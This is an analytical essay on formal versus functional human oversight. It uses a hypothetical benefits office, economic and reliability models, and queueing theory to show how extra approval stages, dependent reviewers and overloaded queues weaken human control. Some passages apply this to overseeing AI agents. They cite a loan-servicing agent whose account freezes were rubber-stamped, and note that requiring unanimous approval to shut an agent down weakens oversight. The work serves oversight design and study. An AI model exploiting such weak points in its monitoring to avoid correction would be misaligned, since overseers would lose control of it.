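# Formal and functional human oversight: when added approval stages weaken human influence over decisions

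## What formal and functional oversight mean

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system, or of other people's decisions, by someone with the authority to intervene. Organisations rely on it where a wrong decision can do serious harm, such as in hospitals, aviation, software releases and public benefits, and a growing number of laws require it for artificial intelligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when their judgment or a rule calls for it. This oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe. An organisation can appear to meet an oversight requirement by giving someone the duty to approve decisions, whether or not that person's judgment still affects what happens. Adding approvals can strengthen this duty while reducing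 the person's influence over the outcome.

### Three signatures at a benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, software produces a list at 9 a.m. of 400 households whose payments will stop at 6 p.m. that day because their declared income does not match tax records. At 2 p.m. a caseworker notices that the software has treated yearly earnings as monthly for 150 of them. The office can correct the list only if a team leader, a finance officer and a lawyer all sign. The team leader signs at 2:40 and the finance officer at 4:30. The lawyer is in a hearing until 6:30, then reads the file carefully, agrees with all of it and signs at 6:40, forty minutes after the payments stopped.

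Formal oversight exists where a rule or workflow gives a person the right or duty to approve, reject or review a decision. Functional oversight exists where the person can notice a problem and act in time to change the outcome. The office had three layers of formal oversight. If its rule had required only the team leader's signature, 150 households would have received their money.

Each signature is an approval stage, where a person or committee must agree before the process continues. Several stages in sequence form an approval chain. The intervention window is the time during which a human decision can still change the outcome, here from nine until six. Response time runs from the first sign of a problem until a human decision takes effect. Here it was four hours and forty minutes, but only four hours of the window remained when the caseworker spotted the error. The outcome also depends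 on the default while waiting, which is what happens until a human decides. In this office the stoppage goes ahead. If the software had held it until somebody confirmed it, the slow signatures would have cost those 150 households nothing, but the office would have made some further payments to families who really had earned too much.

A chain can also fail when there is plenty of time. Suppose all three officials sign by three o'clock, but the caseworker's correction wrongly clears another 20 households. The finance officer sees the team leader's signature, assumes the checking is done, and signs. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a case without examining it closely enough to find a reason to refuse. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, uses the term "ceremonial" review. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses "quasi-automation" for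 an otherwise automatic system in which a human rubber-stamps the decisions.

The finance officer carried out a primed check, a second check by someone who has already seen or heard the first result. In an independent check, the second person does not know the first person's conclusion. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer or group of reviewers detects. An office can estimate it with planted errors, which are known mistakes added to a reviewer's work to test whether the reviewer finds them. The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers change or reject, is easier to count but harder to interpret, because a reviewer who changes nothing may be inattentive or the program may be right.

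In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but gains from doing so only after learning enough about the alternatives. A superior who has learned nothing approves the proposal for fear of choosing something worse. Whoever has the information then controls the decision, although the superior keeps the right to make it. Overload and urgency shift control in this way, and so can a rule that several superiors must agree before they intervene, as at the benefits office.

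Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a well-informed superior may deliberately let small matters pass to keep subordinates willing to take initiative, and save refusals for large ones. The model concerns people with interests of their own, so not all of it applies to software. Its account of uninformed superiors does apply, because an approver who cannot assess a recommendation faces much the same choice whether it came from an employee or a program.

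### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI usually describe the human's position in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must act before the process can produce its result, while a person on the loop watches a process that runs anyway and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace this picture with a causal test. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

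On one well-known scale of automation, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. A human who does nothing therefore blocks the action at level five but permits it at level six. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind.

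Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the process being considered. Payments at the benefits office stop by default, so the officials are on the loop when a payment stops. Each of them is in the loop when the stoppage has to be corrected, because the office requires all three of their signatures for a correction.

On this account, a mandatory sign-off is always a gate, however routine it becomes, but a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop without being an overseer. An overseer must be prepared for the role and positioned to monitor the process consciously and intervene, so as to reduce risk substantially. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

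Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role only, although the same person may also hold an in-the-loop role. This is stricter than the question of influence requires, because a finance officer who reads the file and refuses a bad correction has changed the outcome from inside the loop. Functional oversight includes such a case. Their reason for the stricter definition still deserves weight, since someone whose action keeps a process running is part of it and may lack the distance needed to judge it.

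### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the aim of oversight and derives from that aim four conditions, all of which must hold.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a workflow that ignores the person's input by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.
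- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's attention would wander. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, add threats from another person.
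- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. An overseer who has to file a report after every override, and expects to have no good explanation to offer, may let an error stand.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the fault. The conditions come from conceptual analysis, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the framework has not been empirically validated as a universal test. It still finds the framework useful and applies the conditions to an approval queue for software-writing AI agents, which fails to meet them.

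The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS describes people in such a position as "formally involved but functionally unable" to monitor the system.

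Power and motivation also affect each other. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors' feedback went into the system only once, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers redesigned the screen they used. The study was small and the job low-stakes, but it is plausible that people stop looking for errors when they never see a correction take effect.

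Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the four conditions, not as a fifth condition. An overseer with only a few seconds to react may have too little knowledge, and an override available for a split second may amount to no power. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) do name time in *Humans in the Loop*, where they write of "power, information, judgment, and time". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists it, alongside evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome.

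There is good reason to count time separately in approval chains. An auditor who interviewed the benefits office's three officials one by one would find that each had the authority to sign, understood the file, was fit for work and meant well. The lawyer had lost causal power by six o'clock, but nothing about the lawyer's authority or competence would reveal this, because the time was lost in the queue between the officials. The length of a delay alone does not determine whether a review can still change a decision. Baum and Laux class a slow batch review with real-time intervention as long as it comes before the decisions take effect. A review after that point, however quick, can only shape later decisions.

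### Why organisations add approval stages

An organisation may add an approval stage to catch errors, deter bad proposals, establish who is responsible, or give the people affected a human decision-maker. Legal scholars Crootof and colleagues count nine roles for a human in the loop, including slowing down a fast system, preserving jobs and serving as proof that something has been done.

Catching errors is the most familiar purpose of oversight, and the one that most clearly requires it to be functional. Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan program that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, but the audit does show that many errors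 can remain after human review.

An approval stage can deter bad proposals before they reach the approver. A caseworker who knows that the finance officer reads every correction will drop the careless ones. The finance officer then finds nothing to refuse, even though the stage has improved what is submitted. Deterrence may also reduce the number of good proposals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding projects when a superior is more likely to overrule them.

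A signature also identifies someone who must answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept this as legitimate if the person could really have decided otherwise. If not, the person may become what other writers have called a "liability sponge", someone who is blamed for an outcome beyond their control. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar position from philosophy, because they define moral responsibility as causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing AI agent and approved its freezing of customers' accounts. It argues that the organisation remains accountable, and that the approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed.

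The wish for a human decision-maker has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, human involvement itself shows respect for the person affected by the decision. In the weak version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human matters because of what they do, such as hearing about circumstances the program left out or giving the person a chance to object. An official with no power over the decision can satisfy only the strong version.

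A stage can therefore serve deterrence, responsibility or dignity even if the approver never changes a decision, so judging whether it has failed requires knowing its purpose. The abilities an approver needs also depend on that purpose. Crootof and colleagues explain that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who justifies decisions needs insight into them but no power to alter them. If the lawyer at the benefits office signs so that a court can later question one named official, counting the errors caught is the wrong way to judge the stage. Organisations can abuse this point by finding a purpose afterwards to defend a stage that catches nothing, which is a reason to state the purpose in advance.

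Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, reads the empirical studies as consistently showing that human oversight does not improve a system's performance, whereas Sterz and colleagues call the results mixed. Goldenfein also objects that researchers treat oversight as the same thing regardless of the organisation around it, and this criticism is easier to accept.

Adding an approval stage that is meant to change outcomes can reduce human influence in three ways. Each reviewer may check less carefully because others are checking too, a risk that Gaube and colleagues identified when they documented a hiring process with two designated overseers. Reviewers may start approving out of habit when nearly every case deserves approval. Each added approval also takes time, so a correct decision may come too late to change the outcome.

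## Models of what an added reviewer contributes

The best argument for adding reviewers is a simple calculation. Suppose one reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong decisions. A second reviewer who is equally skilled and errs independently will miss 30 per cent of those the first missed. Together they miss 9 per cent and catch 91 per cent, and a third such reviewer raises the catch rate to 97.3 per cent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives these figures and warns that people who repeat one another's work are rarely this independent.

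Even in the best case, the gains shrink quickly. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points to the catch rate, the third adds 6.3, and a fourth would add 1.9. Adding a reviewer never lowers the catch rate, but this holds only if a single reviewer who spots an error can stop it, the reviewers tend to miss different errors, and each works as hard as someone reviewing alone. The calculation also leaves out the good decisions that reviewers stop by mistake.

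### All must approve, or one is enough

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of arranging reviewers who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, such as an approval chain, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. In a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, so a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another. The working-paper version (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives the algebra. If each of two reviewers accepts a given project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones.

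The table applies both rules to reviewers who each pass 90 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones.

| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers, one approval is enough | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The third stage in the chain blocks another 6.3 per cent of the bad proposals and another 8.1 per cent of the good ones. If 900 of every 1,000 proposals are good, it blocks about 73 good proposals and six bad ones. The stage is therefore worth adding only if a bad proposal does roughly twelve times as much harm as the loss of a good one. That may easily be true at a nuclear plant, but it may not be in an office that corrects benefit payments.

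With two reviewers, a chain and a polyarchy give different results only when the reviewers disagree. The chain rejects all of these cases and the polyarchy accepts them all, so the better rule depends on whether they are worth accepting on balance. Sah and Stiglitz show that when good and bad proposals are equally common and the stakes are equal, the chain does better if a reviewer is more likely to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one. The reviewers in the table meet that condition, since they accept 30 per cent of bad proposals and reject 10 per cent of good ones. But if 900 of 1,000 proposals are good, two such reviewers will disagree about 162 good proposals and 42 bad ones. Accepting the disputed proposals is then better unless accepting a bad one does almost four times as much harm as losing a good one.

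The default outcome matters as much as the number of reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz observe that accepting a project when any one reviewer approves it has the same results as accepting it unless every reviewer vetoes it. The benefits office follows the second kind of rule, because payments stop unless all three officials sign a correction. Suppose each official recognises a wrongful stoppage 70 per cent of the time. If any one official could correct it, the office would correct 97.3 per cent of wrongful stoppages. Because all three must agree, it corrects 34.3 per cent, less than half the 70 per cent that one official with sole authority would correct.

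An extra required signature increases human control over a program when the program needs it to act, and reduces that control when people need it to stop or reverse the program. The people and their skill are the same in both cases. For example, an organisation strengthens oversight by requiring three managers to approve an AI agent's actions, but weakens it by also requiring all three to approve shutting the agent down.

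### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Having two reviewers work independently removes one reason for them to miss the same errors, but they may still do so because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 95 per cent of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 45 per cent. Each reviewer then catches 70 per cent overall. If all errors were equally hard to catch, two independent reviewers with that rate would together catch 91 per cent. Here they catch only about 85 per cent, because most of the errors the first reviewer misses are hard ones, which the second is also likely to miss.

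Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long had to estimate how much one failure raises the probability of another. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, sort the dependence between one task and the next into five levels, and the final edition of 1983 includes an equation for each. The equations give the probability that someone fails at a task after the preceding task has failed, based on N, the probability of failure when nothing else has gone wrong. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five have the form d + (1 − d)N, where d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1.

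The next table applies the equations to two reviewers who would each miss 30 per cent of errors if they worked alone.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Value when N = 0.3 | Catch rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 91% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 40% | 88% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

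The second reviewer's contribution shrinks in proportion to d, from 21 percentage points at zero dependence to 10.5 at high dependence and nothing at complete dependence. Three reviewers who each depend highly on the one before catch 87.3 per cent, which is less than two independent reviewers catch. An organisation with two dependent reviewers may therefore gain more by separating their work than by hiring a third.

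According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann assigned the values of d without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made first estimates from students who ran a simulated reactor start-up. For eight pairs of actions, d ranged from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent. Each estimate rests on only one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed at both actions. The same student performed both actions, so the estimates do not carry over to two people who review one case. They do suggest that dependence varies too much for an organisation to assume a single level.

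The form of the equations is more useful for AI than the values, since it shows what an organisation would have to find out. If all three officials at the benefits office read the same file, dependence between their reviews would be close to complete for any error that leaves no trace in it. Dependence could be low for arithmetic errors that each official recalculates. The second reviewer's value therefore varies with the kind of error, and a single catch rate for the whole chain can hide a kind that no reviewer can find.

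### Reviewers who check less

Reviewers may also put in less effort because they know that others will check. If their misses remain independent, each reviewer's catch rate can fall considerably before the extra reviewer adds no benefit. Two reviewers match the original one when each catches about 45 per cent, because 0.55 × 0.55 is roughly 0.30, the original reviewer's miss rate. For three reviewers, the figure is about 33 per cent each. Dependence narrows the margin, and two highly dependent reviewers match the original one when each catches 58 per cent.

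If one refusal is enough to stop a case, adding a careless second reviewer cannot lower the catch rate unless the first reviewer also becomes less careful. In Cymek's experiments, second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Even conscientious reviewers have a reason to make less effort when there are several of them, because one reviewer's careful work seldom changes the result. If three independent reviewers each catch 70 per cent of bad cases, the third reviewer's scrutiny affects the outcome only in the 9 per cent of bad cases that the other two miss. The same is true of the first reviewer, since the later two would catch 91 per cent of whatever the first let through. A sole reviewer's scrutiny affects the outcome of every bad case. A careful review in the chain therefore prevents about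 one-eleventh as much harm as the same review by a sole reviewer, although it takes just as long.

The third reviewer also sees a different mix of cases. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad and the first two reviewers perform as in the first table, 729 good proposals and nine bad ones reach the third. The third reviewer would be right to approve 81 of every 82. Reviewers in this position learn from experience that approval is nearly always correct, and they begin to approve out of habit.

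A simple model shows how much each reviewer's effort can fall when a second reviewer is added. Suppose each reviewer cares about errors as much as the organisation does, the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the catch rate, and a reviewer working alone would choose to catch 70 per cent of errors. With two reviewers, each one's effort makes a difference only for errors the other misses. If both choose the same catch rate c, then c = 0.7(1 − c), so each catches 41 per cent. Together they catch 65 per cent, which is less than the 70 per cent one reviewer would catch alone.

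This result depends on how steeply the effort required rises with the catch rate. If it rises with the fourth power, so that a light check takes little effort and a thorough one takes a great deal, each reviewer settles at a catch rate of about 54 per cent and the pair catches 79 per cent. Aghion and Tirole find a similar pattern among several owners who supervise one manager and divide the profit equally. If effort rises with the square of an owner's chance of being well informed, adding owners makes it less likely that at least one of them is. If effort rises more steeply, adding owners can make this more likely. Extra reviewers are therefore most useful where a brief look by a fresh person finds a lot, and least useful where finding anything requires reading the whole file.

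Less scrutiny at each stage is sometimes the right policy for the organisation. In an extension of their model, Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer observe a project's value with some error and accept the project if the observed value exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, because the higher bureau checks the lower one's decisions and receives only projects that have already passed once. A slack stage in a chain may therefore reflect a sensible division of work. It becomes dangerous when people rely on a check that nobody is making, as the finance officer does on seeing the team leader's signature.

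Adjusting the thresholds can also change which arrangement is better. When the reviewers' behaviour is fixed, a poorer mix of projects favours the chain, but in an example from Sah and Stiglitz with adjustable thresholds, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good. Both bodies respond to a poor mix by becoming stricter, and the polyarchy also benefits from giving rejected projects a second chance. Tables of fixed pass rates, such as the one above, are a poor guide to the effects of a reorganisation because the pass rates will change.

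### Committees whose members must pay to learn

The same problem arises when reviewers vote as a committee. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) models identical members who first decide whether to make the effort to gather information and then vote. Everyone benefits from what one member learns, but only that member makes the effort, so the members learn less than would be best for the group. Whoever chooses the voting rule must therefore consider both how well it combines the members' knowledge and whether it motivates them to acquire any.

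Persico's main result is that a rule requiring a large majority, or even unanimity, to overturn the status quo can be the best choice only if the information available to each member is accurate enough. This holds regardless of the members' preferences or the cost of the information.

Members' accuracy matters partly because it affects how often one member's vote is decisive. Under unanimity, one member's preparation can bring about a change only if everyone else already supports it. If the members of a committee of seven judge independently and each recognises a justified change 60 per cent of the time, the other six will all support such a change only about 5 per cent of the time, so one member's careful preparation will rarely affect the outcome. If each member is right 95 per cent of the time, the other six will all support the change nearly three-quarters of the time, and preparation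 is much more likely to matter.

The status quo may be safe or harmful. If a hospital committee must agree unanimously to start using a diagnostic program, poorly informed members leave it switched off. A committee that must agree unanimously to withdraw a program already in use leaves it running when its members are poorly informed. Persico's condition applies to both committees, but if the program is faulty, patients are more likely to suffer from the second committee's ignorance.

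Persico assumes that the members are alike, and the case for unanimity is stronger if they are not. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that a more polarised committee acquires more information under a given voting rule, and that someone free to choose both the members and the rule would require unanimity. One member with a moderate bias towards one decision would cast the decisive vote, and the others, strongly opposed to that member, would provide information. On this reasoning, the benefits office might learn more from adding a claimants' representative than a second finance officer, because the representative has a reason to look for facts that the officials would overlook. This result is theoretical, and opponents who must all agree may take much longer to decide.

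Models of this kind usually favour small committees with more than one member. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive the best size for each type of organisation by weighing the gains from further evaluation against its cost. Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, let members talk before they decide and find that the best committee size is limited and does not rise steadily as members' information becomes more accurate. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022), which studies payments to committee members, concludes that a committee should never consist of one person, because a single decision-maker could tyrannise the rest.

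### Superiors who cannot keep up

In many approval chains the reviewers are not equals, and a superior passes judgment on a subordinate's proposal. Aghion and Tirole describe this relationship with two probabilities. The superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior chooses the project that is best for the superior, worth B. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, which is worth αB on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the subordinate's preferred project serves the superior. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The superior's expected payoff is

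EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of becoming informed.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.6 and e is 0.8, the superior determines the outcome in 60 per cent of cases, the subordinate determines it in 32 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 8 per cent. If a heavier workload reduces E to 0.1 and e stays at 0.8, the superior determines 10 per cent of outcomes and the subordinate 72 per cent, even though the organisation's rules still require the superior to approve every project.

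A good subordinate also makes scrutiny less worthwhile. In the model, the superior investigates until a little more certainty is no longer worth the effort. The gain from that extra certainty is (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.5 and e is 0.8, the gain is 0.6B. If both are 0.95, it is just under 0.1B, about a sixth as much. A rational superior will therefore look less closely as the proposals improve. The same would apply to a superior reviewing a program's output. Better recommendations mean fewer errors in total, but the superior is more likely to miss each error that remains.

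Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in overload, because subordinates search harder for good projects when they expect less interference. They conclude that an organisation always does best to give a superior so many subordinates that one more would be a burden if the subordinates' effort stayed the same. Overload works as a believable promise not to interfere, whereas subordinates would have no reason to believe a superior who promised to spend the time on leisure, even if the superior might prefer that.

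In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior loses control, but the subordinate takes more initiative. A program does not search harder when its reviewer is busy, so an organisation that overloads the people who review its software loses control without gaining initiative.

A machine's proposal also may not be based on knowledge of the case. In the model, an uninformed human subordinate recommends inaction because a blind choice could turn out very badly. The superior can therefore infer from a proposal that the subordinate has looked into the matter. A program that ranks applicants or recommends payments may produce an answer for every case, including those for which it has almost no relevant data. A superior who approves its proposals out of ignorance is relying on an inference that no longer holds, unless the program reliably reports when it lacks the data.

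The value of α is also harder to judge. People learn over the years how far they can trust a colleague and on what subjects, but a program may be reliable for one group of cases and poor for another, and its supplier may change it overnight. Even if the program has no interests of its own, its proposals can diverge from what the superior wants because the people who built it measured success differently, for example by counting the money saved on payments but not the families who lost them by mistake.

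Machines can also produce proposals far faster than people can study them. The reviewer who handled 300 proposals from a loan-servicing agent in an eight-hour day would have had 96 seconds for each. If a proper examination takes twelve minutes, the reviewer can become informed about only 40 of them, so E cannot exceed 0.13. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, and found that sending every action for review can be less safe than sending fewer.

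One response to overload is to let the subordinate start without approval and let the superior intervene afterwards. Aghion and Tirole analyse a version in which reversing a project has a cost, so the superior overrules the subordinate only when the loss from leaving the project alone exceeds that cost. This reserves interventions for serious cases, which is an advantage as long as the cost is fairly low. Each further signature needed for a reversal raises the cost, so the superior will let larger errors stand.

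### Whether redundancy can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding security forces at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons. Safeguards that look separate may fail together from one cause. People may shirk when they know others are also checking. People may also take greater risks because a safeguard protects them.

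Norman illustrates the first reason with the DC-10 airliner, which had redundant hydraulic lines. In one accident, damage to a single part of the fuselage destroyed all of them. This is complete dependence in Swain and Guttmann's sense. It removes the benefit of redundancy but leaves the system no worse off than it would be with a single line. Redundancy does harm only if it leads people to shirk or take greater risks, or if the extra safeguard itself creates a problem.

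As an example of shirking, Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem and concludes that fewer would have been more likely to find the fault. The arithmetic supports this only weakly. For 100 independent reviewers to do worse than one who catches 70 per cent of faults, each would have to catch less than about 1.2 per cent. Shirking on that scale is possible, but it is at least as plausible that most reviewers never examined the switches, or that they all relied on the same drawings. In either case, removing reviewers would not have helped, but assigning one to check the switches might have saved the spacecraft.

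Two independent reviewers let through 9 per cent of bad proposals where one reviewer let through 30, so greater risk-taking would have to more than triple the number of bad proposals before the public was worse off. If the reviewers are highly dependent, they let through 19.5 per cent, and an increase of just over half is enough. A weak check that people believe to be strong is therefore the most likely to do net harm. If a second check instead deters bad proposals, the public benefits even more.

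Norman adds a fourth reason to Sagan's three, which is that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. In an approval chain, staff might split a large change into several small ones that need no signature, or keep using an old approval for a new purpose. The added approval stage then still exists formally, but the riskiest decisions no longer pass through it.

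These arguments show how redundancy can fail, but not that it usually does. Watson and Sides (2018), two consultants who reviewed human checking for a British nuclear operator, in effect reply in *Check Mate* that the outcome depends on how an organisation designs the check. They observe that organisations often add a check as a "knee-jerk" reaction to a failure, without asking how the check itself might fail or how it will affect other tasks. Common faults include telling the checker what the first person expects to find, and asking someone to check a colleague of higher rank.

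At the nuclear operator, two-person checks had become a superficial routine. This had also led staff to take other safety-critical checks less seriously, including those meant to be independent. If the same happens elsewhere, a useless approval stage also weakens the useful ones, because people learn to treat them the same way. Watson and Sides acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well human checking works, so their framework is better read as a list of things to examine than as a tested remedy. Most of that list could apply to people who check an AI system's output. However, nuclear workers usually check whether a valve or switch is in a known correct position, and a reviewer of AI recommendations may have no such standard.

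Watson and Sides also distinguish checks that prevent errors from checks that reveal them. A colleague who confirms that a worker has a hand on the right valve prevents a mistake. A colleague who later finds the wrong valve open reveals a mistake, which helps only if someone can still close it before the plant is harmed. All the catch rates above assume that errors can still be corrected before they cause harm.

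## Models of delay and the time left to intervene

A reviewer who finds an error changes the outcome only if the correction takes effect while the intervention window is still open. Functional influence can therefore be defined as the probability that both things happen. If C is the catch rate, R the response time and W the part of the window that remains at the first sign of a problem, then

functional influence = C × P(R ≤ W).

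The multiplication is valid only if response time does not depend on whether the reviewer catches the error. Subtle errors probably take longer to confirm, so the formula may overstate human influence over them. Adding an approval stage to the end of a chain usually raises the chance of catching an error (C) but also lengthens the response time (R). Whether the added stage increases human influence depends on how much time is left to intervene.

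### The parts of response time

Response time has six parts:

- Detection: someone recognises the first sign as a problem.
- Notification: the news reaches a person who can act on it.
- Queueing: the case waits while that person is busy or away.
- Review: the person examines the case and decides.
- Handover: the case and its background pass to the next person.
- Execution: someone carries out the decision and it takes effect.

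In an approval chain, detection and execution happen once, but queueing, review and handover happen at every stage. In the benefits office's failed correction, the finance officer signed at 4:30 and the lawyer at 6:40. Between those signatures, the file spent two hours in the queue and ten minutes under review. The payments would still have stopped if the lawyer had read the file in one minute, but a deputy who could sign during the hearing would have kept them going.

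A reviewer's place in the process also affects how soon they can notice a problem. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a person may approve an AI agent's plan, confirm a transaction, watch the agent at work or inspect the result, and that the information, delay and workload differ in each position. Someone who approves a plan early has plenty of time but cannot see a wrong account number that the agent will enter later.

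### Why queues grow so quickly

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random around a steady average rate. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ) hours,

provided that λ is smaller than μ. A reviewer who can handle 10 cases an hour spends six minutes on an average case. At 8 arrivals an hour, each case takes 30 minutes to get through, including the wait. At 9 arrivals it takes 60 minutes, and at 9.5 it takes 120. At 10 or more, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average.

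The times rise so steeply because a reviewer cannot use the idle time in a quiet half-hour to handle cases that arrive later. A busy half-hour leaves a backlog, and a reviewer with little spare capacity needs a long time to clear it.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the average wait before a review begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average review time, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). At 9 arrivals an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the first factor is 9. In the simple model c² is 1, so a case waits 54 minutes for a six-minute review. If every review took exactly six minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would fall to 27 minutes.

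AI can push reviewers towards their limit by multiplying cases while the hours available for review stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, or 10,000 in a million. If the reviewer above handles the flags, 900 harmless actions an hour produce 9 cases and 950 produce 9.5. So an increase of less than 6 per cent in the agent's activity doubles the time each flagged case takes. At 1,000 actions an hour the reviewer can no longer keep up, even if the agent never does anything wrong.

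AI can also make the work less predictable. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, people take an hour on average to do a task by hand. If an AI system drafts the work, a person checks it for half an hour, but 15 per cent of the drafts contain errors that the person misses and that need lengthy repairs later. The AI route takes only 51 minutes of human time on average, but the time varies far more from task to task. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for manual work. The AI route has the shorter wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour. The manual team is then so close to its limit that saving nine minutes a task matters more than the added variation.

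An AI system can help an overloaded team keep up, but only if checking and correcting the AI's drafts takes less human time than doing the work by hand. If 1.1 tasks arrive every hour and each takes an hour by hand, a team that can supply one hour of work per hour keeps falling further behind. It can keep up if the AI system drafts at least 61 per cent of the tasks.

Congestion can also lower the catch rate. Bartolucci and Vivo assume a rational reviewer who knows that each minute spent on one draft keeps the others waiting. This reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as the queue grows. In one of their examples, the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent when risky drafts become more common, so a draft with a 25 per cent chance of being wrong is no longer checked. This result comes from the model's assumptions, not from observing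 reviewers, but it shows that reviewers may skip checks under pressure for reasons other than laziness.

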